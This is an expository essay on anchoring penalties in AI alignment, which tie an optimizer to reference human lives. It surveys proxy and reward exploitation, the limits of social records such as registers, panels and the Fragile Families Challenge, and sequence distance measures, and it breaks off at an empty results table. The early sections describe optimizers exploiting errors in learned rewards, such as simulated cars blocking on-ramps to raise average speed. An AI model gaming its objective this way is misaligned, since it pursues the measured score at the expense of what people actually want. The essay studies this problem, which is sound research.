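# Distance measures between human lives: what an anchoring penalty holds in place and what it misses

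## What an anchoring penalty is and why it needs a measure of closeness

An anchoring penalty is a term that designers add to an AI system's objective. It penalizes the system more as the lives it brings about move further from a reference set of real human lives. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. It addresses the worry that a system very good at raising some number attached to human life may do so in ways that make people's lives worse.

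An objective is the quantity a system tries to maximize. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, researchers call it the reward. An optimizer is any process that searches for the actions or outcomes that score highest on an objective. A proxy is a quantity that stands in for something people value but cannot easily measure. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health, and GDP for welfare.

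### Why the highest-scoring worlds may be the wrong ones

Suppose a developer wants an AI to make human lives go well. Nobody can write a formula for wellbeing, so the developer trains a model to estimate it. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) describes a small version of this, in which a model reads a short scenario and rates how pleasant it is with a single number. The model does well if its numbers rank the scenarios as people would. One pair of scenarios compares learning of a cancer diagnosis on a birthday with learning of one on a wedding day.

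Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want providers of large language models to offer an opt-in mode that serves users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval of the next reply. They regard validated psychometric instruments, such as standardised psychological questionnaires, as useful targets for this mode. They also note that the outcomes that matter arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so training relies on quicker signals such as engagement or emotional resonance. They write about chat assistants, not systems that rearrange whole societies, but a learned score of wellbeing would face the same shortage of good signals at either scale.

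The learned score of a world can be treated as its true value plus an error. Among lives like those in the training data, the errors should be small, because the data corrected the model there. Far from the data, nothing has corrected the model, and the errors can be of any size. An optimizer that compares a handful of ordinary options will mostly pick good ones. Even without malice, a strong optimizer that compares an enormous range of possible worlds and takes the highest scorer will tend to pick one with a large error in its favour, because such an error raises a world's rank just as real goodness does. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) makes the general point that an agent tasked with maximising a learned utility function has an incentive to find and exploit the function's errors.

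Experiments with language models show the pattern. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a controlled study from 2023 in which Gao and colleagues trained a model against a proxy reward and checked it with a stronger reward model that stood in for the true reward. As the model moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the stronger model's reward rose at first and then fell.

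*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more tangible example, using a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim was short commutes and the proxy was average speed, a sensible choice because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. The optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never park on a ramp, so ordinary driving had not shown that average speed could rise while commutes got longer.

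*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) holds that a human value function robust against every attempt to game it should be safe to optimise, but lists this robustness as an unsolved problem. Such a function would make an anchoring penalty unnecessary. Until one exists, anchoring is a proposal for optimising a score that is decent near familiar lives and unreliable elsewhere.

### The formula

If the score is trustworthy close to lives that people have actually led, an obvious remedy is to charge the optimizer for leaving the neighbourhood. Instead of maximising the score alone, it maximises

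score(w) − λ × distance(w, reference lives)

where w is a world the AI could bring about. The score is the learned estimate of wellbeing. The reference lives are recorded human lives, or a probability distribution that someone has fitted to them. The distance is zero when the lives in w match the reference and grows as they depart from it. The Greek letter λ (lambda) is a number, zero or greater, that sets the exchange rate: how many points of score the optimizer must gain to justify one unit of distance.

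The structure of an anchoring penalty comes from penalties on an AI's impact on the world. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives that structure as the specified reward minus λ times the deviation of the current state from a baseline state, and treats the baseline, the deviation measure and the scale λ as separate design decisions. One well-known example, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals, compared with a baseline action (*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, 2026). An anchoring penalty uses a different baseline. Impact penalties usually compare the world with what would have happened had the AI done nothing, whereas an anchoring penalty uses reference lives, which are a record of what has happened to people.

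This example uses invented numbers for three worlds to show what λ does. The first world is life as it is, the second is a real but modest improvement, and the third is far from anything in the data and badly overrated by the score.

| World | Score | Distance | Total at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life as it is | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Modest improvement | 60 | 4 | 60 | 56 | 52 | 48 |
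| Overrated world | 95 | 30 | 95 | 65 | 35 | 5 |

With λ at 0 or 1, the optimizer chooses the overrated world, and the penalty makes no difference. At 2, it chooses the modest improvement, which is the desired result. At 3 and above, it changes nothing, so the penalty provides safety but leaves diseases and injustices in place.

In this example, the useful range of λ runs from about 1.35 to 2.5, and a designer who doesn't know which world is overrated has no easy way to find it. There may be no useful range in environments where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, and human societies seem to be such environments. Lindner and colleagues point out that in these environments an agent may do nothing unless λ is small, and a penalty with a small λ may fail to prevent harm.

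For one way of measuring distance, Laidlaw and colleagues use theory to recommend a penalty weight of λ = σ√(1 − r²). Here r is the correlation between the proxy and true reward under a base policy, which is the trusted pattern of behaviour they anchor to, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under that policy. A better proxy therefore needs a lighter penalty, with λ at about 0.44σ for a correlation of 0.9 and about 0.87σ for a correlation of 0.5. But r depends on the true reward, which nobody can compute for human wellbeing.

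Still, penalties of this kind can work very well. In the traffic simulator, the base policy had a true reward of about −2,280 (higher is better). Optimising average speed without a penalty lowered it to about −57,380. The best penalised version reached about −1,150, which is better than the base policy and close to the −930 from training directly on the true reward. These results are for the best λ tried, and the simulator could compute the true reward.

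The outcome in the table changes if the distance compares only a few recorded properties of lives, such as working hours, income and reported mood, and the overrated world happens to reproduce those. Its distance then drops from 30 to 3, and it beats the modest improvement at every λ. The optimizer picks the overrated world up to a λ of 15 and life as it is beyond that, so no setting gives the modest improvement. Tuning λ can't fix a distance that puts the wrong world close by. In a related result for language models that learn from an automatic checker of their answers, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds that a penalty on departure from a reference model limits how much the model changes, but not the direction in which it changes.

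### What "close" can refer to

So a lot hangs on the distance, and the word "close" covers at least three different comparisons.

One measure of distance compares two individual lives, using records of each person's days, work, household and health. A designer needs it to check whether a life the AI proposes resembles any life that somebody has led.

We can also measure closeness between two populations by comparing their distributions, such as the spread of incomes or the share of people who work at night. A divergence is a number for how far apart two distributions are. Populations can match even when individual lives do not. If everyone woke up tomorrow in a stranger's circumstances, every distribution would be the same as today, but nearly every life would be badly disrupted. It is also possible for every life to be close to a real one while the population is unlike any in history, as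 it would be if everybody led a near copy of one contented retired teacher's life.

The remaining comparison is between what the AI does and what humans do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) state the principle in their title, *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, where "I" is a trusted policy, such as a human demonstrator's. Developers use this form when they train a language model on human feedback. They reward it for answers that a learned model of people's preferences rates highly and subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference version of the model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a system that maximised the learned reward alone might exploit errors in that reward. The penalty's coefficient corresponds to λ, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as setting the penalty for moving away from the reference.

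Similar behaviour can easily lead to very different lives. Laidlaw and colleagues also worked with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the proxy put weight on saving money on insulin. One policy chose actions close to the base policy's and only tended to give slightly less insulin, but over time these small differences pushed the patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The opposite could also happen. If an AI designed a vaccine overnight, it would be doing something no human does, yet most people's lives would go on much as before. An anchoring penalty in the strict sense measures distance between lives, one by one or as populations. Penalties on behaviour are closely related and a possible substitute.

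Wang and colleagues write that holding a system near a reference can be useful, but that it also suppresses potentially valuable improvement and hides the deeper question of what the objective should be. Their objection applies to all anchoring penalties. A defender of anchoring can agree and add that systems still need a safeguard while that question is unanswered.

### The argument against a workable distance

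In the argument that an anchoring penalty will protect the wrong things, "substance" is shorthand for meaning (a life's point and coherence), relationships (their quality, not their number) and agency (a person's power to shape their own life).

1. A distance between lives needs features, that is, recorded properties to compare.
2. Workable features are legible: easy to record in standard categories and to compare across people.
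3. Legible features are surface proxies. They stand in for something valued and can come apart from it.
4. An optimizer exploits whatever the measured features leave out.
5. So a world can lose substance while its measured distance from real lives stays small.

The steps come from separate literatures, and people who hold one of them need not hold the rest.

The standard illustration of the first step is a spinning fan. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss penalising an agent for changing its environment, and observe that the choice of representation and metric could decide whether the fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. Similarly, a marriage can be perfectly stable in a register of households but different every evening in a record of conversations. Few people would deny that a distance has to compare something, but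 it is less clear that people must pick the features by hand. A model might learn its own, and a penalty on the AI's behaviour doesn't need a list of life features.

The second and third steps draw on Neth, who argues that people use simplified proxies because some of what matters is difficult or impossible to measure, so they track a subset that is easy. Both steps can be challenged. Anderson and colleagues maintain that validated instruments can already measure several long-run outcomes, including reduced regret, better self-regulation and better relationships. If they are right, a "workable" measure can cover more than routines and incomes. A critic might answer that a questionnaire about relationships is just another surface proxy. That may be true, but it has to be shown case by case. It also matters how closely a proxy depends on what it stands for. Someone without friends would find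 it hard to keep up the diary of someone with many, so holding the diary in place gives the friendships some protection.

The argument depends mostly on step four. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the others no weight, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. Neth examines a formal model, from a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which maximising a proxy under limited resources drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. He cautions that the result concerns the long run, and that whether the world ends up worse than it began depends on how much the omitted features were contributing at the start.

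With anchoring, unlike in the simple model, a feature can be missing from the score, the distance, or both. If the distance leaves out friendship but the score values it correctly, the optimizer isn't pushed to sacrifice it. Substance is at risk when the score and the distance both get the same feature wrong. This condition is narrower than step four suggests, but perhaps not by much, because the people who build the score face the same limits of measurement as those who build the distance and may well use the same records.

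The conclusion is only about what can happen. A defender may accept it in full and reply that an anchored optimizer still does far less damage than a free one, and the traffic results support this reply. The critic needs the stronger claim that worlds which keep the statistics but lose the substance are easy enough to reach, and score well enough, for an optimizer to settle on one.

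## What the available records of human lives contain

How much a world can lose without its statistics changing depends on which statistics people keep. Nobody has an archive of whole human lives, so a designer who wanted reference lives would have to assemble them from data that governments, researchers and companies collect for their own purposes. The table lists the six main kinds of data and shows how each might record an invented person, a 41-year-old nurse whose closest friend has just moved abroad.

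| Record | A row about the nurse | Coverage | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative register | 1 March, age 41, nurse, hospital sector, monthly salary, municipality | Nearly everyone in a country | Whenever she deals with an institution |
| Household panel | This year's interview: married, two children, household income, health satisfaction 7 of 10 | A sample, often tens of thousands | Typically once a year |
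| Time-use diary | 18:10 to 18:50, cooking, at home, with a child | A sample | One or two days per person |
| Momentary mood sampling | Tuesday 15:42, at work, with colleagues, mood 62 of 100 | Mostly volunteers | Several times a day for a week or two |
| Life-satisfaction question | 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 | National samples in many countries | Once, or once a year |
| Digital trace | Account number, 21:14:07, episode 3, watched for 38 minutes | Users of one service | Continuously |

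The friend does not appear in any of these rows. Her departure might show up indirectly, as a lower mood score or an extra hour of television, but a head cold could produce the same changes.

### What each kind of record leaves out

Administrative registers have by far the widest coverage. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) presents life2vec, a model of life histories that draws on Danish registers covering about six million people, with entries dated to the day on work, pay, benefits, address, education and health. A hospital visit is reduced to a date, a diagnosis code, a type of patient and a degree of urgency, and income to one of 100 levels. But a register gains an entry only when someone deals with an institution. It can contain the dates of a wedding and a divorce but nothing from the years between, and if someone never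 sees a doctor about their depression, it leaves no entry. To study how outgoing people are, Savcisens and colleagues had to add answers from a separate questionnaire study, with items such as "On most days, I feel cheerful and optimistic".

Household panels cover relatively few people but record many aspects of their lives, because researchers return to the same families for years and can ask about anything people are willing to answer. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) used the German Socio-Economic Panel to train a language model on about 65,000 lives. The panel combines dated events (a diploma, a new job, a birth, a diagnosis) with repeated measurements of income, occupational prestige, and satisfaction with life and health.

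Panels can also record relationships. An American panel, the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, asked nine-year-olds, "How close do you feel to your mom?" They chose one of four answers, from "extremely close" to "not very close". In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) describe a girl, Hennessey, who chose "not very close". In an interview years later, she said that her mother had ignored her when she needed her, had fought with her physically, and had sometimes thrown her out of the house or called the police. Another girl might choose the same answer simply because she gets on better with her father, and the distance between the two girls on this feature would still be zero.

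A time-use diary records a whole day, activity by activity. In the American Time Use Survey, an interviewer asks one member of a household about the previous day, starting at four in the morning, and notes what the person did, where, and for most activities with whom. Coders then sort the answers into standard categories, which don't distinguish a silent, hostile dinner from a happy one. Each person is interviewed only once, so the survey gives a good picture of how a population spends a particular day of the week but shows almost nothing about how one person's weeks fit together.

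Momentary mood sampling would at least detect the hostility. Participants report what they are doing and how they feel when their phones prompt them at random times, so they don't have to reconstruct last month from memory. People tire of the interruptions, which keeps most studies short. The scores also don't show whether a bad hour was part of something the person would gladly choose again, such as a night with a newborn.

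A life-satisfaction question asks people to rate their life as a whole, usually with a single number, and is cheap enough to use in surveys of entire countries. *Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses for wave 1 of the Global Flourishing Study* describes the design of one such study, which has nationally representative data on wellbeing from 22 countries. The number doesn't include the person's reasons, so a 7 from someone whose life has gone well looks the same as a 7 from someone who has stopped expecting much.

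Digital traces are the most plentiful records, but they are designed with the least thought for human lives. In *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen recalls asking researchers who were building an AI to make "good art" how they had measured good art. They had used Netflix data on hours of engagement. When he objected that this might reward addictiveness, they said they would happily use a better measure if he could show them a large dataset of one. He thinks such a dataset is very unlikely ever to exist. Lundberg and colleagues note that digital and administrative sources may cover far more people and features than surveys do, but that the features may be less useful for predicting how lives turn out.

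The six sources rarely cover the same people. The register has the nurse's salary, but the diary survey reached a different nurse, and the mood scores came from a student. A reference life with every feature filled in would therefore be largely a composite of different people, based on a statistical model's estimates of which features occur together. It would also draw more on recent lives in countries with well-run record offices. Savcisens and colleagues call the Danish registers arguably the most comprehensive in existence, and most people who have ever lived left nothing comparable.

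### Why these features and not others

Cost explains much of why the available records cover salaries better than friendships. The tax office already collects a nurse's salary, so a researcher pays little extra to get it, whereas an hour of conversation about her friendships requires a trained interviewer and someone to interpret the transcript. Cost alone doesn't explain why the answers come in fixed categories, or why institutions so often prefer a crude number to a good judgment they could afford.

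In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the political scientist James Scott uses a country road to explain "legibility", a term he established in his book *Seeing Like a State*. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford. People in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road. Each name gives locals the fact they most need, but an ambulance dispatcher who hears "the Durham Road" can't tell which road it is. State maps therefore call it Route 77, which identifies the road to any stranger but doesn't indicate where it leads. An AI system that compares millions of lives across many countries likewise needs features that mean the same thing everywhere, and much of what people know about their own lives does not come in that form.

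Scott also argues that measuring something can change it. In the late 1790s, the French government, known as the Directory, began to tax houses by their windows and doors, which an assessor could count from outside and which tracked the size of a house almost perfectly. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, which Scott says affected rural health for more than a century. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, foresters concerned with revenue counted timber and ignored the fodder, medicines, insects and birds. Their successors planted forests to suit the count, with trees of one species and age in straight rows. Yields held up for nearly a century and then fell steeply, because the uncounted plants and animals had been building the soil.

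The historian Theodore Porter attributes the pressure to quantify mostly to distrust. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) calls quantification "a technology of distance", suited to audiences who don't know one another and have no reason to take anyone's word. His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had long weighed the costs and benefits of dams loosely. Railways and power companies publicly attacked its figures, and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, produced contradictory ones for the same dam on the Kings River in California. That dispute lasted more than a decade, and conflicts like it pushed the agencies towards uniform rules of calculation. American accountants faced similar pressure in the 1920s and 1930s. Some of their leaders argued that accounts mislead without expert interpretation, but regulators feared for investors'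 confidence and insisted on standard categories.

An anchoring penalty would attract this kind of suspicion on a much larger scale. Whoever chose the reference lives would have to defend the choice to people with a great deal at stake, and a table of household incomes is easier to defend than interviewers' judgments that certain friendships were good. So even a designer with unlimited money for interviews would have a reason to use income data instead.

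Standard rows can badly misdescribe a life even when each is correct by its own rules. In *Funny Numbers*, Porter (2012) describes how Pliny Earle, who ran an asylum in nineteenth-century Massachusetts, re-examined old reports of high cure rates. One patient had entered an asylum that Earle had once directed 59 times in 29 years and left as "recovered" 46 times, which counted as 46 cures when cures were counted by discharge. Earle found the problem by linking the rows for each person. The Danish registers now do this routinely, so better record-keeping can repair some of these faults.

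Nguyen thinks that other faults are permanent, because they come from what makes data useful. Data has to make sense to people who share no background with whoever collected it, so collectors remove whatever only an insider would understand. As a professor, he gives each student's essay a letter grade and writes paragraphs of comments fitted to what that student is trying to do. Only the grade gets used outside the class, because a university can average grades but not paragraphs. His university's database has a box for notes, but anyone who compiles totals leaves the notes out.

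He takes a sharper example from Porter's history of measurement. A "hide" was once the amount of land that would support an average family. To measure one, an assessor had to understand the soil, the fish in the rivers, the deer in the woods and what a drought would do to them all. Measuring in acres requires none of this knowledge, and large bureaucracies switched to acres. The hide is a much better unit for comparing how well families live, but a distant official can't check it.

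Categories also reflect the interests of the people who drew them up. Nguyen, citing work by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, reports that the international classification of diseases has separate entries for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. For falls in nature, it has only "cliff" and "other", which includes haystacks, trees and embankments. Anyone who built a distance on these codes would unintentionally make urban accidents look more varied than rural ones.

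Nguyen's recent book, *The Score* (2026), is about people taking a metric for their own goal, which he calls value capture. 99% Invisible's *The Score* recounts the book's opening story, in which Nguyen absorbed his profession's habit of ranking philosophers by where they published, wrote what would rank well, grew bored and nearly quit after ten years. Value capture poses a different problem for anchoring than missing features do, because grades, rankings and step counts may already have bent some recorded lives towards what the records contain. The records may therefore not be a sample of how people live when left to themselves. Schneier on Security's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024) argues that software has made Scott's kind of abstraction faster and ubiquitous, which would mean that more recent records are more affected.

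None of the three wants to abolish numbers. Nguyen calls public metrics a powerful weapon against bias and corruption, and Porter says that modern methods of quantification are not "evil or false". The economist Brad DeLong, in a reply to Scott that Cato Unbound summarises, argues that a state can't protect people it can't see. Similarly, if poor or remote communities leave few records, an AI system's penalty computed from records gives them little protection, and the remedy is more legibility.

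Their accounts strongly support the second step of the argument against a workable distance, that workable features are legible. They give less support to the third step, that legible features are surface proxies. Much of what registers record, such as a death, an eviction or a broken hip, matters in its own right, and a distance that compared only such things would still rule out many terrible worlds.

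The range of records that can be used as data is also growing. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958. Until recently, such free text was too laborious to use as data on thousands of people. A model that can read a million diaries removes much of that work, but it does less to reduce distrust, because a sceptical outsider can't easily check how the model turned a diary into a score.

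### The Fragile Families Challenge

If records captured most of what shapes a life, they should allow decent predictions of what happens next. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports an open competition that tested this, using data from the panel that asked children about their mothers. The panel follows children born in large American cities around 2000, through interviews with parents, teachers and the children, home visits and psychological tests.

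Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or joined job training. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), the preprint of Lundberg and colleagues' study, reports that entrants could see the outcomes of 2,121 families, while the organisers used another 530 for a running leaderboard and held back the remaining 1,591 until the end. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using machine learning.

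The organisers scored each outcome as

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true outcome for a held-back family, ŷᵢ the prediction, and ȳ the average among the families whose outcomes entrants could see. A perfect set of predictions gets 1, and guessing the average for everyone gets 0. The best entries got about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four. In terms of typical error (the square root of the average squared error), 0.2 is an improvement of about 11% on guessing the average, and 0.05 is an improvement of about 2.5%.

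A simple regression on four variables predicted almost as well as the winning entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something closely related. For every outcome, the predictions of the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to what actually happened.

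The predictions are poor however they are scored, but the low scores for different outcomes are not quite comparable. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that 6% of the training families had been evicted, while 21% had experienced a layoff, and that R² is hard to interpret across events that differ so much in frequency.

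### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg and colleagues carried out 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. The main interviewer didn't know the child's grades or the prediction, so as to be less tempted to fit the story to the result.

They sort the failures with an identity from statistics. Let X be a person's recorded features, Y the outcome and f(X) the prediction. The expected squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

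E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The first part on the right is how much outcomes vary among people with identical recorded features. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error because a better algorithm cannot reduce it, though changing the features or the outcome can. The second part, learning error, is how far the prediction is from the true average outcome for those people. Irreducible error is the part that matters for anchoring, because any distance computed from the features alone is zero between people whose features are identical.

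The interviews revealed several sources of prediction error. One was coarse measurement, as in the case of Hennessey. The model predicted a grade average of 2.71 for her, on a scale from 1 to 4, but she reported 1.25. Another was a feature that the survey could have included but didn't. Lola did better than predicted (3.75 against 3.04). When she was young, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents' address got her into a better school. Other causes came too late for any survey at age nine to record. Bella's father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles took his online classes in the basement for one term, played video games and reported 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother made him move back upstairs.

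Learning error was probably large as well. Even if every feature were a yes-or-no answer, 12,942 of them would allow 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. An expert who cut the list to 1,000 features and considered only their separate and pairwise effects would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 families.

The interviews produced no short list of missing questions, because the survey had missed something different in each family. In one family, it was a landlord who built a gym in the basement so that the boy could train. If this holds generally, adding five or ten well-chosen features won't fix a distance measure, and adding thousands will make a model that learns from them less reliable unless the number of recorded lives also grows.

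The low R² doesn't measure how much the records leave out. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises the possibility that life trajectories are inherently unpredictable over six years. Irreducible error includes both facts that nobody wrote down and accidents that no earlier record could have held. Interviews with 40 families, many of them picked because the model had failed on them, can't show how much of the error is due to each. People looking back on their lives can also find a cause for almost anything, whether or not the interviewer knows the grades.

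An anchoring penalty compares lives as they unfold, or the simulated lives that the AI's plans would produce, so it doesn't have to forecast as the entrants did. Either comparison can include what happened after age nine. A Danish register would record the death of Bella's father almost at once, so her case is a problem for prediction but hardly one for distance measures. Lola's and Hennessey's cases do pose a problem for distance measures, because a neighbour's daily help and a frightening mother might never be recorded.

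Better predictions wouldn't show that the records are complete either, because a record can be good enough to predict who will die young and still have no entry for the nurse's friend. Savcisens and colleagues report that life2vec predicts early death from the Danish registers more accurately than earlier methods. They take this as evidence that detailed data makes individual lives more predictable than the Challenge suggested, and they may well be right.

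## How two lives are turned into a single distance

A panel or a register holds many entries for each person, but an anchoring penalty requires a single number for each pair of lives. Sociologists have computed such numbers for decades. In 1983, Andrew Abbott urged his field to study careers and family histories as whole sequences, and he and his colleagues later adopted a technique that biologists and computer scientists already used to compare strings of symbols. The researcher codes each life as a sequence, assigns a weight to each kind of difference, and adds up the weights.

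### From a record to a sequence

A common code gives each year of a life one symbol. *A comparative review of sequence dissimilarity measures* (Studer and Ritschard, 2014) uses JM-JM-SM-SM-SM for two years as a junior manager followed by three as a senior manager. Another code lists only the dated changes, such as a promotion at 32. Either way, the researcher first chooses a fixed list of symbols, and the distance between two lives can reflect only the differences that those symbols record.

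Studer and Ritschard distinguish five ways in which two sequences can differ: the states they contain, the total time in each state, the age at which each state occurs, the length of each unbroken spell, and the order of the states. Two sequences can match in some of these ways and differ in others. Let E be a year of education, U a year of unemployment and F a year of full-time work. E-U-U-U-U-F and E-U-U-F-U-U have the same totals, so a measure that compares only total times gives a distance of zero. Yet the first person was unemployed for four years in a row and then found a job, while the second found one after two years and lost it.

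### Counting the differences

Two invented women, Karin and Doris, have these records.

| Event | Karin's age | Doris's age |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves school | 18 | 18 |
| Starts work | 19 | 20 |
| Marries | 27 | 27 |
| Has a first child | 29 | 30 |
| Has a second child | 32 | – |
| Divorces | – | 41 |
| Retires | 65 | 65 |

Jaccard overlap is the number of event types that occur in both lives, divided by the number that occur in at least one. If every birth counts as the same type, the two women share five of six types, an overlap of about 0.83. An overlap of 1 means that the types are identical, and subtracting the overlap from 1 gives a distance. The overlap doesn't depend on order, dates or repetition, so changing jobs thirty times counts the same as changing jobs once. The multiset Jaccard, a variant that counts repetitions, gives 5/7 here, or about 0.71, because Karin had two children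 and Doris had one.

Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. We can turn Karin's sequence into Doris's by replacing the second birth with a divorce, so the distance is 1. This measure takes account of the order of events but still ignores their dates. It also counts every edit the same, whether it replaces a birth with a divorce or one job change with another.

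For dates, researchers can use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to shift one set of ages onto another. When both lives have the same number of events, n, we can list each person's ages in order and average the gaps:

W = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The gaps between Karin and Doris are 0, 1, 0, 1, 9 and 0 years, so W is 11/6, or about 1.8 years. Most of that comes from pairing Karin's second child at 32 with Doris's divorce at 41. This simple form uses only the ages, so it can pair events of different kinds.

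### Putting a price on each difference

Optimal matching, the technique that Abbott made popular in sociology, is edit distance with adjustable costs. The distance between sequences x and y is the total cost of the cheapest set of edits that turns one into the other:

d(x, y) = min Σ cost(edit)

The researcher decides how much substituting one state for another adds to the distance, for each pair of states, and how much inserting or deleting a state adds. These amounts largely determine which lives count as close.

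Studer and Ritschard show one way to make the substitution costs less arbitrary. They describe four working statuses by two attributes, a level of responsibility (senior manager 4, manager 2, employee 1, unemployed 0) and whether the person is jobless. The substitution cost is the average of the difference in responsibility divided by 4 and a second number, which is 1 if exactly one of the two people is jobless and 0 otherwise. Swapping an employee for a senior manager costs 0.375, and swapping an employee for an unemployed person costs 0.625, which seems sensible. But this order depends on which attributes we list. If we keep only responsibility, the first swap costs 0.75 and the second 0.25, so an employee is now much closer to an unemployed person than to a senior manager.

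The cost of insertions and deletions controls how much timing matters. Suppose two seasonal workers alternate between a job and unemployment every half-year for three years, one starting with the job and the other without it, so they are never in the same state at the same time. With the first set of costs above, changing all six half-years costs 6 × 0.625 = 3.75. If each insertion or deletion costs 0.5, deleting the first half-year and adding one at the end costs 1, so the distance falls to 1. If each costs 5, the same shift costs 10, so the distance stays at 3.75. Someone who cares about the pattern of a working life would choose the low cost, while someone who cares about whether two friends are ever free in the same season would choose the high one.

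Costs can also come from data. Some researchers set a low cost for swapping two states if people often move from one to the other. Studer and Ritschard question this. Under such a rule, a wave of redundancies would make employment and unemployment count as more similar. They instead propose low costs for swapping states that tend to lead to the same future.

Critics of optimal matching have long objected that the edits and their costs have no sociological meaning. Insertions really occur in DNA, but no real process turns Karin's life into Doris's by deleting a child. Studer and Ritschard accept that one person's life is hardly a transformed version of another's, but they think the comparison is worth making if it reflects differences that matter socially. In their 2016 article, *What matters in differences between life trajectories*, they conclude that no single measure is best for every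 purpose. Some measures still perform badly at the job their users want them for.

Costs must also be consistent with one another. If deleting one state and inserting another costs 2 in total, substituting one for the other directly should not cost 10. When the costs are consistent, optimal matching has all the properties that mathematicians require of a distance: it is the same in both directions, a detour through a third sequence is never shorter, and it is zero only when the two sequences are identical.

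### Two women with the same record

That last property holds for sequences. It doesn't hold for lives, because many different lives can have the same sequence.

A third woman, Renate, has a record that matches Karin's line for line, including the ages and the trade. Karin chose bookkeeping because she liked it, and she still looks forward to seeing her husband in the evening. Renate's father picked her trade, and she married because her parents expected it. Her husband keeps the bank book and decides whom she may see. She has stayed for nearly forty years because she could never afford to leave.

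The Jaccard overlap between Karin and Renate is 1, and their edit and Wasserstein distances are 0. Adjusting the costs in optimal matching can't separate them, since a cost applies only where two sequences differ. Doris is one edit away from Karin. Suppose Doris's husband was like Renate's, and she has lived much as she wanted since she left him at 41. Doris's life is then closer to Karin's in everything Karin values about her own, but every measure puts Renate closer. A system anchored to these sequences would be penalized for helping Renate to leave, but not for turning Karin's marriage into one like Renate's.

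A defender of anchoring can answer that the record contains too little, and that adding a yearly question about life satisfaction would separate the two women. It might, unless Renate has come to expect so little that she answers much as Karin does. Even if they answer 8 and 5, the designer still has to decide how many points of satisfaction should count as much as one divorce. The example shows only that two lives can be very different and still have a distance of zero. How often this happens depends on how much the coded events usually reveal about the rest of a life.

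### The measures at work in LifeSentence

The study of LifeSentence, the language model trained on German panel data, gives some idea of how these measures behave on real lives. Liu and colleagues coded the lives of 65,606 people using 20 types of event. Each person had at least ten recorded events, including any from the panel's biographical questions. Nine of the types, such as marriage, separation and widowhood, concern partners and children. The others cover education, jobs, military or community service, diagnoses, retirement and death.

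The events carry details such as the name of an occupation or an illness, but the Jaccard and edit measures use only the event types. A hairdresser starting work therefore counts the same as a physicist starting work, and a diagnosis of asthma the same as a diagnosis of cancer. Neither measure uses the panel's yearly figures on income, occupational prestige and satisfaction. Some events are also assumed. Where the panel had no record of an early retirement, the researchers entered a retirement at the statutory age of 67.

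In one test, Liu and colleagues gave the model a person's history up to a random point and had it generate the remaining events, predicting 23 years ahead on average. They compared the generated life with the real one, and did the same for several simpler models, including two older kinds of neural network for sequences, the LSTM and the GRU, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Model | Jaccard overlap (higher is closer) | Edit distance | Wasserstein distance |
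|---|---|---|---|
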